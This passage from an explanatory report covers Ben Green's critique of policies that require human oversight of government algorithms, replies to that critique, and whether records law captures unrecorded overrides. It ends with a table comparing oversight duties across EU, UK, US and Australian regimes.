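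### Ben Green's criticism of oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, argues that oversight rules can do harm even when agencies follow them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made entirely by software, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful".

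These laws and policies all assume that people can recognise and correct bad recommendations. Green argues from experiments and field studies that people usually can't do this reliably. They follow wrong advice, reject good advice and add their own biases. A rule that requires a human overseer can legitimise a flawed system, because the system's defenders can point to the overseer as a safeguard. The rule can also shift blame from the agency and the supplier to a frontline employee.

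Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting one. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and decide whether to approve it.

One reply to Green is that imperfect oversight can still prevent some harm. The call workers in Allegheny County followed most of the wrong labels but rejected many, and without discretion they would have had to follow them all. But the bail judges mostly did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, which supports Green's argument.

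Another reply is that oversight fails when organisations set it up badly. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) argues that overseers are effective if they have the power to change what happens, enough understanding of the system and the situation, control over their own behaviour, and suitable intentions. An overseer with 200 flags a day and no time to read them lacks the necessary understanding, which an employer could fix.

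Both replies are good reasons to keep the power to override, but they are a weaker answer to Green's complaint that governments adopt oversight without checking whether it works. M-25-21 requires agencies to test a system before deployment, but does not specifically require them to measure how often the people overseeing it catch errors. OPM's guidance on hiring is better here because it covers what officials do as well as the written procedure.

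Informal overrides make the evidence Green wants harder to collect, because a log that counts them as approvals can make effective overseers look worthless.

### Overrides that leave no record

US records law covers some telephone calls. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* restates the requirement that federal agencies' policies document all substantive decisions reached orally, including by telephone. If Ruth worked for a federal agency, her agreement with the investigator to close a file would arguably be such a decision.

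A note of the call would have to record what they decided, but not necessarily that the system had recommended something else. The guidance also lets agencies destroy "intermediary" records once the next record exists, so an agency that classified flags as intermediary might lawfully delete the only evidence of an override.

Ruth's spreadsheet of late-paying employers might also be a federal record. Employees can treat rough notes as personal files if they never circulate them or rely on them in a decision, but Ruth relies on hers. The same distinction would apply to an employee who asks a chatbot about a claim. Using the chatbot does not by itself create a record, according to the National Archives, but relying on its answer in a decision is one reason to treat the answer as a record.

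These duties still depend on the employee writing something down or saving it. None of the regimes below explicitly requires an organisation to look for unrecorded overrides, for example by investigating a sample of cases where staff appeared to follow the recommendation. An organisation with a general duty to monitor a system could choose to do this as part of that duty.

| Regime | Must the organisation name a person? | Must that person have power over the output? | Must staff record overrides? | Status in December 2026 |
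|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | It must assign competent overseers, but not an owner | Yes, in individual cases | Not explicitly | Duties start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Australian government policy | Yes, an owner for each use in scope | Not explicitly | No | In effect, with owners due by 15 December 2026 |
| UK algorithmic transparency records | Yes, usually by job title | No | No | In effect |
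| US federal memorandum M-25-21 | Yes, whoever accepts the risk of a high-impact use | Not explicitly | No | In effect |
| US bank guidance | No | No | No | Replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026, not enforceable |
| UK senior manager rules and SS1/23 | Yes, a senior manager for model risk as a whole | Over the bank's management of models, rather than each output | The regulator expects banks to document them | In effect |
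| EU Capital Requirements Regulation | Yes, whoever is responsible for each override | Yes, to approve overrides | Yes, of inputs and outputs | In effect for banks that use their own ratings to calculate capital |
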